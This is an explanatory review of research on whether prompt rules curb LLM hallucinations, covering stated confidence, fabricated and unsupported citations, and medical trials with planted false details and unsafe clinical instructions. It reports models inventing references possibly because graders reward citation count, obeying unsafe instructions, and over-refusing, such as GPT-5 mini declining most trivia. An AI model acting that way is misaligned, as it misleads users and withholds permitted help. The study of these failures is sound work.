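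The models' stated confidence may be a better signal than consistency of whether an answer is right. When the models gave a confidence score with each answer, the score was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Claude. The corresponding figures for agreement among the repeated answers were only 77% and 79%. Three repeats give a coarse measure of agreement, and the questions were easy for both models, which got more than 90% right. With so few errors, these percentages could easily shift. But if the pattern holds on harder questions, a hedging rule that matches wording to consistency would rely on the weaker signal.

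### How far a stated number can be trusted

If a model's numerical confidence estimates are more accurate than its hedges, a developer could ask for a number and have software choose the wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to choose the wording, using a list of hedging phrases that several language models have rated by how much confidence they convey. A model then rewrites the finished answer to include phrases for the right confidence level, without changing the answer's meaning.

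The confidence score, however, depends on how one asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence in it again with two other prompts. In one they asked for the chance that the answer was right, on a scale from 0 to 100, and in the other for the chance that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The prompts are logically equivalent, but the scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If software hedged every answer below 80%, switching prompts would have changed whether four to nine of the 99 answers were hedged, which is a lot when each model made only eight or nine errors.

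The timing of the request for a confidence score also matters. DeepSeek's confidence was close to its accuracy when it gave the score with its answer. When the researchers asked for the score in a second message, its average confidence fell to 78%, although 91% of its answers were right.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed older models ten questions at a time and asked, before the models answered any, how many they could get right. On expert-level chemistry, this cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.49 to 0.16. On college biology, it raised Llama 3 70B's error from 0.01 to 0.17, because Llama got 90% right but underestimated how many questions it could answer correctly. The critics' objection does apply here, since the method lowered confidence on easy and hard material alike. An estimate for ten questions also can't show which answers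 need a hedge.

Other parts of the prompt can also change a model's stated confidence. Xu and colleagues asked models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, though their accuracy was similar. Many system prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert. A line such as "You are an experienced injury lawyer" may therefore raise the stated confidence that a hedging rule below it is meant to lower.

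A separate confidence score for each claim in a longer answer would let software hedge only the low-scoring claims. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and score its confidence in each claim. Its average confidence was 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five claims that Wikipedia contradicted. One of those five scored at least 90%, so software that hedged only claims below 90% would have left it unhedged.

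## Whether a citation rule produces real and supporting sources

Unlike a hedge, a citation lets the reader check a claim, but only if the source is real. A model without a search tool has to supply titles, authors and dates from memory, so a rule that demands references can add false ones to a legal answer that is already wrong.

### References from memory

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, had four models write a short academic paragraph with a reference list on each of 144 questions, without searching. The basic prompt asked for exactly five references. A second prompt added a range of publication years, a third asked for a literature survey with eight references, and a fourth told the model not to claim access to its training documents. A fifth combined these three demands. The models produced 17,443 references in total.

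The researchers' software looked up each reference in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two databases of scholarly work, and scored the closest match:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in authors' surnames, y is the agreement on the year and v is the similarity of the journal or conference names, each from 0 to 1. A reference with a score of at least 0.85 counted as existing. One with a score below 0.60, or with no match, counted as fabricated, and anything in between counted as "unresolved". A real title with the right year and journal but invented authors scores 0.80, so it is unresolved. A reference whose only error is a year that is off by two or more scores exactly 0.85, so it counts as existing.

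The table gives the share of references that the software confirmed as existing:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Literature survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| No claim of access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| All three | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

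Requiring references from a set range of years lowered the share of confirmed references more than any other single demand. Claude Sonnet's share fell by more than two thirds, even though only 1.5% of its references had dates outside the range. A developer who checked only whether the model obeyed the rule would have missed this drop. Every range ended in 2025, and the typical one covered five years, so the models had to recall papers that had had little time to appear in their training text.

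References that the software left unresolved can be real or fabricated. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand. Of the 32 that the software had classified as existing, 31 were real, and of the 33 it had classified as fabricated, 29 were fabricated. Of the 35 unresolved references, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain. If the same proportions hold for Claude Sonnet under the basic prompt, its share of fabricated references rises from 15.7% to about 37%.

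Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, found that models recall a paper's authors much less accurately when the paper is rarely cited. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. They combined the names on the true list and the model's list, and defined the error rate as the share that appeared on only one of them. If a paper has four authors and the model gives two of them plus an invented one, three of the five names don't match, and the error rate is 60%. The rate exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. Most papers are closer to the first group, since half of the 1.9 million papers from which the researchers drew their sample had seven citations or fewer. A multiple-choice test suggested that the models often had the right authors in memory but couldn't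 retrieve them.

### Asking for confidence and a quota

Some citation rules include a warning against invented sources. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The system prompt told them to "only cite papers you are confident exist" and, in the next sentence, to list at least eight. These instructions conflict if fewer than eight papers meet the confidence requirement.

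In Naser's database check, 55.0% of the references failed when the user asked for the most important papers on a topic, and 74.1% failed when the user asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The request for recent work had a higher failure rate with every model.

Naser reports that between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the references were fabricated. The check counted a reference as fabricated if its match scored below 80 out of 100, but when another model searched the web for 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, it judged 71 of them genuine. Accepting such references lowers the range to 9.3–23.8%. However, the overall failure rate of about 42% was lower than the rate for either kind of request, apparently because Naser also counted papers that the models had picked from a list in the prompt. The models therefore did worse when citing purely from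 memory than the original range suggests.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave about half as many references as the other models and had the lowest fabrication rates by the original measure. They may have followed the instruction about confidence over the quota. Naser didn't test the quota without that instruction, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction helped.

In a control condition, Naser's system prompt told the models not to cite papers, and none of their 3,030 answers contained any references. Naser also concludes from this that models fabricate references only when asked for them, but the result shows only that the models followed that instruction.

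In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 "realistic and credible" references in a given field of computer science and forbade an empty list. Across 13 models and about 332,000 references, the share that the researchers' software could not match to a real title ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 50.9% for GPT-5, far above what Naser found for the smaller GPT-5-mini. The two studies also differed in their subjects and checks, but a model that must meet a quota has to keep writing references after it runs out of papers it remembers. Asking for 30 references instead of 10 made no consistent difference, so even the smallest quota may have been more than the models could fill with real papers.

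The date mattered here too. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with almost 99% of those dated 2025.

Xu and colleagues also compared citing with and without online search. The average share of invalid references was 52.7% offline and 54.8% online, and GPT-5's share rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. These figures give little evidence about models that look up their sources, because the researchers accessed all the models through an intermediary company and used its settings, which may not have activated the models' own search tools. They also turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time as search.

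### The same questions with and without a request for citations

All these prompts demanded references, so we can't tell from them what the demand itself does. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked the same 900 questions in four ways. One version added no instruction, one asked for at least two academic citations, and one said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources, to control for length, since longer answers have more room for references.

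The questions covered US federal case law, medicine and science. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct reference. Naboulsi tested 12 versions of three open models on them. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters and were based on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Three versions had only pretraining, and the other nine were also trained to follow instructions. None had a search tool.

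These are the shares of answers from the nine instruction-trained versions that contained at least one fabricated reference:

| Instruction | Answers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Give a long answer | 47.1% |
| Give at least two citations | 68.9% |

The request for citations did much more harm than the request for length, though the size of the harm depends on how the references were checked. After statistical adjustment, Naboulsi puts the rise in fake references at 34% to 74%. The original checking method, which accepted some fake references as real, gave 32% to 57%. Adding three more models left the rise almost unchanged.

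Part of the increase occurs because answers contain more references when the request is included, and each extra reference is another chance to invent one. Across all 12 versions, about two thirds of answers contained a reference with or without the request, but the average number of references per answer rose from 0.87 to 1.48. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references, the effect of the request shrank a great deal but didn't disappear.

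When the prompt let the models admit uncertainty, they cited less often. Only 32% of answers contained any reference, so at most 32% could contain a fabricated one. When the prompt asked for two citations, about 52% of answers across all 12 versions contained a fabricated reference. Permission to admit uncertainty therefore led to fewer answers with fake references, though possibly only because the models cited less often. A developer who wants references from a model without search would do better to write "cite a source only if you are sure it exists" than to set a quota such as "cite at least two sources".

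Naboulsi also looked for a signal that a model could use to leave out its fake references. Given one fabricated and one real reference, a simple classifier could tell which was fabricated about 89% of the time from the internal activity of one 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote them. Question difficulty didn't explain this result. Naboulsi warns that it doesn't mean the model knows which references are fake, but it does suggest that a lack of information isn't the only cause of the fabrication.

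The incentive to guess could explain why models don't use it. Naboulsi trained another program to rank answers by superficial features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. In 86% of pairs, it ranked the fully trained model's answer above the one from the same model before instruction training, largely because the fully trained model's answer contained more citations. A grader who doesn't look up references would reward the same thing. Naboulsi doesn't claim to prove that such rewards cause fabrication, since the models may just be following the request to cite.

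### Real sources that don't support the claim

Search largely removes the need to invent references, because the model can copy a link from the results. The more common failure is then an unsupported citation, and researchers measure it with two ratios:

citation recall = (claims that their cited sources support) / (claims that need a citation)

citation precision = (citations that support their claim) / (all citations)

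Suppose an answer makes ten claims that need a source. Eight have one citation each, two have none, and six of the eight citations support their claims. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. A model could raise its precision by citing sources only for its safest claims, but its recall would fall.

These measures came into use in 2023, when Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* applied them to search engines that write answers. Gao and colleagues built a benchmark for cited answers that year, and their way of measuring recall became standard.

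The best recent measurements concern research agents. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a search tool and a system prompt that prescribed a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. Software then opened each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. These are the results for five of the models:

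| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only checked whether a few links worked would get a much too favourable impression of the citations. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, at 58.8%. The three open models produced a report with usable citations for only 17–40% of the questions.

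The scoring method may explain some of the low scores. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, though it may have applied to only the last one. This would penalise a model for citing after each paragraph, as OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-5.2 instructs. The judge also failed any claim that the cited page didn't mention, so a failed claim may still be true.

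The most worrying result for citation rules is that models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues raised each model's limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. OpenAI's advice to search whenever the model is unsure may therefore help it find the right statute but also make it more likely to attribute a deadline to the wrong one.

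*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions two other benchmarks, with widely varying results. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, built from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality, and the most penalties were in medicine and law.

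A real identifier can also lead to the wrong source. In tests of biomedical research agents, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports that 13.0% of 4,545 citations to papers in PubMed, a medical database, and 20.3% of 231 citations to registered clinical trials pointed to the wrong source. Answers with such a citation were about as likely as other answers to meet the benchmark's requirement for grounding in evidence, often because they also cited a source that did support them. So a single citation, good or bad, doesn't show whether an answer's conclusion is sound.

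### One added sentence in a research agent

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested a stricter citation rule on AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia. In AI-Q, some models search the web and write notes, and another, the orchestrator, turns the notes into a report with citations. The researchers appended one instruction to the orchestrator's prompt, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations," and compared reports on 50 questions with and without it.

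Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, and precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0%. A separate score for report quality stayed the same. The standard errors on recall were 3.9 and 3.2 points, so the gain of about 5 points could be due to chance.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced each error to the model that introduced it, which gives some idea of what the instruction changed. Before the change, the orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors. About 30% of its errors were claims its notes didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting a citation or relying on a note with no source. After the change, it caused 77.0% of the errors, and about 40% of those were unsupported claims.

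One can combine these shares with the recall figures to estimate how often the orchestrator made something up:

before: 35.5% × 0.847 × 0.30 ≈ 9% of claims

after: 30.4% × 0.77 × 0.40 ≈ 9% of claims

By the same method, its citation mistakes fell from about 21% of claims to 14%. The estimate is rough because the researchers traced the original errors in only 20 reports. But it suggests that the instruction made the orchestrator better at citing what it had read and did not reduce how often it invented claims.

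Changing the material given to the orchestrator worked at least as well as the instruction. When the researchers gave it short extracts from the web pages instead of the other models' notes, recall rose to 69.7% and precision to 94.1%. The notes were the weak point, since 71% of their sampled sentences contained a mistake, compared with 4% of the extracts.

Citation quality also depends on the model behind the agent. TrajectoryKit, an agent that runs entirely on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, had a citation recall of 7.1%. Hirsch and colleagues found that it repeatedly made up precise statistics and cited real sources that didn't contain them. A rule that every statistic must have a source wouldn't stop this, because these statistics already cite one.

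### Whether the claims become truer

Few experiments have tested whether a citation rule makes claims more accurate. Naboulsi compared answers with and without a request for citations but scored only the references. Hirsch and colleagues required citations in both conditions and measured whether the sources supported the claims. Onweller and colleagues included a citation rule in every condition.

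Asking for sources may not change much in products that search by default. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compares answers to mental health questions asked with and without the words "List your Sources." The average number of citations rose from 27.3 to 37.2 for ChatGPT but hardly changed for Perplexity (9.2 to 10.3) or Google's AI Overview (13.4 to 12.3). The share of citations to government and other public sources rose by about two percentage points. These figures measure the number and type of sources, not the accuracy of the answers.

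*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compares the quality of answers with and without citations. On factual and summary questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, scores rose from 36.7% to 52.6% with a method that adds citations after the answer is written. But the score measures how closely an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, which is a poor measure of whether the answer is true. The method also makes the model try again, up to three times, when a citation is invalid, so a developer who only adds a rule to the prompt shouldn't expect the same gain. On yes-or-no questions, where the models tended to leave citations out, the plain prompt scored best.

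A direct test of whether citation rules make claims more likely to be true would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a model questions with known answers and the same search results each time, vary only the citation rule, and mark each claim as true or false without looking at its citation. A second version, in which the model chooses whether to search, would show how much of any improvement comes from the rule prompting it to search. Without such tests, the case that citation rules improve accuracy rests mainly on the benefits of search, which a developer can require without asking for citations.

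### What reference-checking software catches and misses

Software is good at finding references that don't exist. Xu and colleagues built CiteVerifier, which searches scholarly databases and then the web for each title, and flags the reference if it finds no title that is at least 90% similar. They checked 400 of the model-written references it had flagged, and 392 were invalid. They also checked 400 that it had passed and found no mistakes.

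The same tool raised mostly false alarms on published research. It flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in 56,381 conference papers. Only 739 of these (29%) were invalid, while 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The tool wrongly flagged fewer than one reference in a thousand, but nearly all the references were valid, so false alarms still outnumbered the invalid references it found. Sorting the flagged references took 16 people about a month. A firm can therefore trust a flag much more when checking a model's raw output than when checking documents its staff have already reviewed.

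CiteVerifier compares only titles, so it passes a real title with invented authors. The score Zhao and colleagues used takes authors into account, but it left 36% to 61% of references unresolved. Such software also depends on what its databases contain. The academic databases in Naboulsi's study don't cover US case law, so a genuine court opinion would look fabricated if checked against them. For the legal questions, Naboulsi used CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and treated a case it couldn't match as unverifiable instead of fake. The study excluded state courts because CourtListener's coverage of their unreported decisions is incomplete, which would also be a problem for a firm checking citations about state filing deadlines.

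Asking a model to do the check is much less reliable. Xu and colleagues showed their 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked whether each was accurate. The models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing, and GPT-5 scored 36%. The best model scored 56% by calling almost every reference invalid. The researchers turned on search for this test through the same unreliable switches, so a model that actually searched might do better.

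A developer without access to a database can use repetition as an easy first filter. In Naser's data, 89% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real work, compared with 29% of those it gave only once. Of the references that at least three models gave, 96% matched. However, the filter favours famous works and would throw out many real but obscure ones.

None of these checks shows whether a source supports the claim. To test that, software has to read the source, usually with another language model. The method that Hirsch and colleagues used to classify errors matched human annotators' verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences. Such a tool is useful for comparing two prompts over hundreds of answers, but it will often be wrong about whether a source supports a single claim, such as a deadline.

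A developer must also decide what the software does when it can't find a cited source. If the assistant writes "You have three years, under section 214" and the software finds no such section, deleting the citation leaves "You have three years", which is still wrong and now harder to check. The software should withhold the claim too, or have the model search for the statute.

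## Tests of cautionary prompts in medicine

The experiments on penalties and hedging mostly used trivia or exam questions, so any false claim came from the model. In the most direct medical trials, researchers put a false claim into the question and tested whether a cautionary line in the prompt would stop the model from building on it.

### One invented detail per case

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues prepared 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians validated. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025) gives examples including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". One chatbot described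 Casper-Lew Syndrome, also invented, as a rare neurological condition that causes fever, a stiff neck and headaches.

The researchers gave the 300 cases to six models, including GPT-4o, under three conditions: standard settings, an added cautionary prompt, and a temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word. This produced 5,400 answers. An answer failed if it elaborated on the invented detail.

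At standard settings, the models failed 66% of the time on average. The cautionary prompt reduced this to 44%, and the failure rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, so the false explanations weren't just a result of random sampling.

Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half". That is about right for GPT-4o, but the average error rate across all six models fell by only a third. Calculating from the published averages, the rate for the other five models fell from about 69% to 48%, so even with the reminder they still explained the imaginary test or disease in almost half of the cases.

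### What the prompt said

According to HealthDay, the prompt told the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. According to Mount Sinai, the prompt also reminded the model that the information provided might be inaccurate.

The instruction to acknowledge uncertainty is an ordinary hedging rule, but the reminder about inaccurate information is more specific. A user who mentions Casper-Lew Syndrome implies that it exists, and a model can usually accept such implications because most conditions people ask about are real. The reminder directs the model to question the user's information, as the test required. The trial compared the whole prompt with no prompt, so it can't show how much each part contributed. A hospital that copied only the instruction to acknowledge uncertainty might see a smaller effect.

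### GPT-5 with and without the caution

In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5. Without a cautionary prompt, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, but with one it did far better:

| Model | Elaborated on the invention, no caution | With a cautionary prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
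| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

This is some of the best evidence in favor of cautionary prompts. A single prompt can't teach GPT-5 which diseases exist, so the model must already have had enough information to treat most of the invented terms as suspect. It didn't use that information by default, but the prompt made it do so.

Research on other kinds of false request supports the same conclusion. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that five models mostly went along with illogical requests about drugs, even though they had the knowledge to see what was wrong. Targeted training improved their responses. The GPT-5 result suggests that a prompt can produce some of the same improvement, at least in a model that follows instructions well.

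### What the prompt does to real details

Every case in the trial contained a made-up detail, so a model that doubted every unfamiliar term would have had a perfect score. In a hospital, however, most unfamiliar terms are real. A doctor who asks about a rare genetic disorder and is told it may not exist loses time and may stop taking the model's warnings seriously.

Suppose a hospital assistant gets 1,000 questions that each mention an unusual test or condition, and 20 of these terms are mistakes, such as a misspelt name that matches nothing. If the assistant declines to elaborate on mistaken terms as often as GPT-5 does with the cautionary prompt, and warns the user each time, it will catch about 18 of the 20. If the prompt also makes it doubt 5% of the 980 real terms, it will give 49 false warnings, so only 18 of its 67 warnings, or 27%, will be correct.

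The 5% is hypothetical, and the true figure for GPT-5 could be much lower or much higher. There is some reason to worry, because a plain "I don't know" rule made the smaller GPT-5 mini decline about 70% of a set of trivia questions, many of which it would have answered correctly. A hospital could measure how often the model questions real details fairly easily, by pairing each invented detail with a rare but real one and running both through the same prompt. The share of invented details the model questions, minus the share of real ones it questions, would work much like the targeting score.

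The GPT-5 study also found misplaced caution. Omar and colleagues presented each of 500 emergency cases with 32 different descriptions of the patient's social or demographic background, and once with none, while keeping the clinical facts the same. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment in every case, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. GPT-5 was responding to the label and not to anything in the patient's condition.

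### Reminders against unsafe instructions

Another Mount Sinai trial, published in September 2026, tested whether short reminders could stop models from carrying out unsafe instructions. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* gives the example of a request to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce the workload. Some versions presented the request as urgent or as an order from a supervisor. The model then chose one of four actions, including obeying, continuing the recommended monitoring and asking a clinician for help.

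The researchers wrote three short reminders that encouraged the model to verify requests that conflicted with safety or refer them to someone else, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. Potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% without a reminder to 10.1% with one, and they fell in 19 of the 20 models.

The 10.1% rate of harmful choices with a reminder seems to be an average over all three wordings, so the wordings were probably not chosen for their success. UA.News reports about 1.18 million harmful choices out of more than 10 million, or roughly 11.7%. This matches the expected rate if a quarter of the runs had no reminder and the rest were divided among the three wordings, since (16.6 + 3 × 10.1) / 4 ≈ 11.7. A developer who writes a similar reminder therefore has a reasonable chance of a similar effect.

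The 10 million answers make the trial look more precise than it is. They came from 601 cases, of which 501 were variations on 50 templates and 100 came from a database of hospital records. The researchers ran each combination of case, instruction and reminder ten times. In 80.4% of these groups, the model chose the same category of action every time. In the rest, its choice varied, sometimes between a safe action and a harmful one. A hospital that tries a new reminder once on each test case could easily mistake chance variation for improvement.

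It is also unclear which models the study tested. An earlier version, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, lists proprietary models among the 20, while Market Business News describes them as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. If the published trial used only open models, its results may not apply to a hospital that uses a proprietary model such as GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

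Like the trial with invented diseases, this one could not detect excessive caution, because a model that referred every request to a clinician would never make a harmful choice. It was also a multiple-choice test, whereas an assistant that writes free text has to ask for help without being shown that option.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Doctors rarely ask about diseases that don't exist. A more common danger is that the model makes its own mistake when answering a sensible question, and how well it resists planted falsehoods may be a poor predictor of how often that happens.

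In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, experts reviewed GPT-5's treatment recommendations for cancer cases with no planted errors and found few obvious fabrications, such as nonexistent drugs. More often, a plausible plan departed from the guidelines. GPT-5 repeatedly suggested 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bones, every six months for three years. That schedule exists for osteoporosis, but doctors typically give cancer patients the drug every 3 to 12 weeks, generally for up to two years before reassessing. Three of the four experts called the recommendation incorrect, and the fourth called it a hallucination.

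Omar and colleagues' cautionary prompt would probably not have prevented this error. The user had supplied no false information, and the schedule is clinically validated, though for the wrong disease. An invented disease's name is a clue because it is absent from the model's training text. Every term in this answer is familiar, and GPT-5's training text may include the osteoporosis schedule many times.

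The researchers think that a stricter prompt, such as an instruction to use only oncology guidelines, could likely have prevented the mistake. They left it out to keep the test close to real use. That was sensible, because a developer would usually think of such a specific rule only after seeing the error. A rule tied to a subject might work better. Anthropic's own prompt forbids Claude to give a child's dose from memory, and a similar rule for cancer drugs would have required GPT-5 to look up the schedule whether or not it was unsure. It would also have slowed GPT-5 down on the schedules it remembers correctly.

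A discharge note may give the wrong advice about a real drug. Like an invented name, this error comes from outside the model, but the note contains no unfamiliar word that would signal it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. A cautionary prompt should help with wrong drug advice only if the model has enough information about the drug to detect the error.

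GPT-5's results also suggest that a model can improve at one of the two abilities without improving at the other. It made measurable gains in radiation oncology, yet without a cautionary prompt it accepted invented details more often than GPT-4o did. This comparison is loose because the studies used different cases and different measures of success. Researchers could test the same dozen models on both planted falsehoods and ordinary cases, with and without the same cautionary prompt. If the models that improved most on the planted falsehoods also became more tentative about their own wrong recommendations, but not about their right ones, a hospital could use the planted test as a cheaper substitute for expert review. Until someone shows this, a model's low score for accepting fake diseases isn't good evidence that it will be tentative about its own wrong recommendations.

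### How the caution compares with other remedies

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies that had appeared by April 2025. They sorted the remedies into seven categories, and a plain cautionary prompt isn't one of them. The closest is self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own output. For five of the categories, the review gives a range for how much the remedy reduced hallucinations:

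| Remedy | Reported reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Experts who check the output | 85–95% |
| Retrieval of medical documents | 30–50% |
| Knowledge graphs (databases of medical facts and how they relate) | 25–45% |
| Self-reflection | 20–35% |
| Specialised training | 15–25% |

Comparing the prompts' results with this table makes the prompts look more effective than they are. The average reduction of 33% in the trial with six models would fall in the middle of the table, and the 88% for GPT-5 would be similar to the figure for expert review. But those percentages describe one kind of error, which the researchers had placed in every case, while the studies in the review counted many kinds in tasks that ranged from answering patients' questions to reading medical images. Basu and Huynh considered the studies too different to combine statistically. They rated only 11 of the 44 as high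 quality, and seven of the 44 were themselves reviews.

The low figure for training calls for the same caution, because most of these studies are older than the methods that reward calibrated confidence. The figure seems to contradict the view of prompting's critics that training is the better remedy.

It is more plausible that documents help, because they can correct errors in a model's memory. But *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* reports that models with search or step-by-step reasoning hallucinated less but still at a significant rate. Basu and Huynh found that systems had trouble retrieving relevant material on rare conditions, where a model's memory is also likely to be weakest.

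### A nursing system that dropped a feature

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation Across Multiple Hospitals in Taiwan* (2026) describes how Chen, Wu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, to draft nurses' shift handover notes at three hospitals. Like other developers who put a model into a hospital, they had to decide whether the remaining errors were acceptable.

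The hospitals' software collected each patient's records and sent them to the model with a separate prompt for each part of the note. Every prompt included an instruction to use only the records provided and to add no new values, assumptions or inferences. Several prompts also had an abstention rule with fixed wording. For example, if a patient had no recent X-rays or scans, the model was instructed to write "No radiology reports available." A nurse then reviewed and confirmed each note.

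One prompt asked the model to list the patient's temperature, pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs from the past eight hours. The team dropped the feature because it judged the risk of invented values unacceptable despite the ban.

The decision makes sense even if the model rarely invented a value. A false blood pressure of 120/80 looks just like a true one, so a nurse could catch it only by comparing every number with the record, which would use up much of the time the system saves. The hospitals also had little to gain from using the model for vital signs, because these were already in the nursing system as numbers, which ordinary software can copy exactly.

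Unlike the prompts for X-rays, surgery and wounds, the published vital-signs prompt has no fixed reply for missing readings. A model that must fill in a table with eight kinds of entry may be more likely to make up a missing value if the prompt doesn't specify what to write instead. It's unclear whether a fixed reply would have made the feature safe enough, but it would have been easy to try.

Another prompt shows how hard it is to apply a ban on inferences throughout a document. It asked the model for nursing recommendations based on the patient's data, including which interventions to prioritise and what to monitor. Making recommendations from records requires drawing inferences from them, so the model had to break one instruction to follow the other.

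The rest of the system cut the average time nurses spent on notes from 3.5 to 4.3 minutes per patient, depending on the hospital and shift, to between 1.2 and 2.5 minutes. Chen and colleagues left a fuller study of the notes' reliability for later, so these results don't show how many invented values the ban prevented. To find out, a hospital would need people to compare drafts with records and classify each error. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) propose a method for doing this with medical summaries, starting with a taxonomy of errors.

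### Verification and its cost in time

The second version of MedROAD, an electronic medical record system, includes an assistant built on Claude that interprets patients' results. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Boulanger, the system's developer, reports that mandatory web verification in this version cut errors from about 10% to 3% but made responses take three to five times as long.

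The evidence for the 70% reduction is thin, though a reduction that large would be impressive and fits the argument that a rule works best when it makes the model look something up. Boulanger repeats the figures from an earlier paper on V2 without retesting them. The same article describes V2's latency figures as estimates from the design, not measurements, so the three-to-fivefold delay may be an estimate too.

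Whether the delay matters depends on the task. Boulanger estimates that the newer version, V3, takes about 1.8 seconds to write an explanation of a patient's risk. If verification slowed this by the same factor, a doctor would wait between five and nine seconds. That is tolerable for a note in the chart, but the extra time would add up for a nurse who asks a dozen quick questions during a round.

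In Boulanger's V3, statistical models calculate the risk that a heart patient in intensive care will deteriorate, and update it every five minutes. The language model only explains the score and the measurements behind it, and isn't supposed to make a diagnosis. Software checks whether the explanation is grounded in the facts and replaces it with a standard text if it isn't. The language model therefore doesn't estimate confidence, and the design doesn't depend on it obeying a hedging rule.

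On 5,049 patients, the risk score had a calibration error of 0.001, but always predicting the average risk of 4.4% would do about as well. A more useful measure is how often the system scored a period with a bad outcome higher than one without, which was about 82% of the time.

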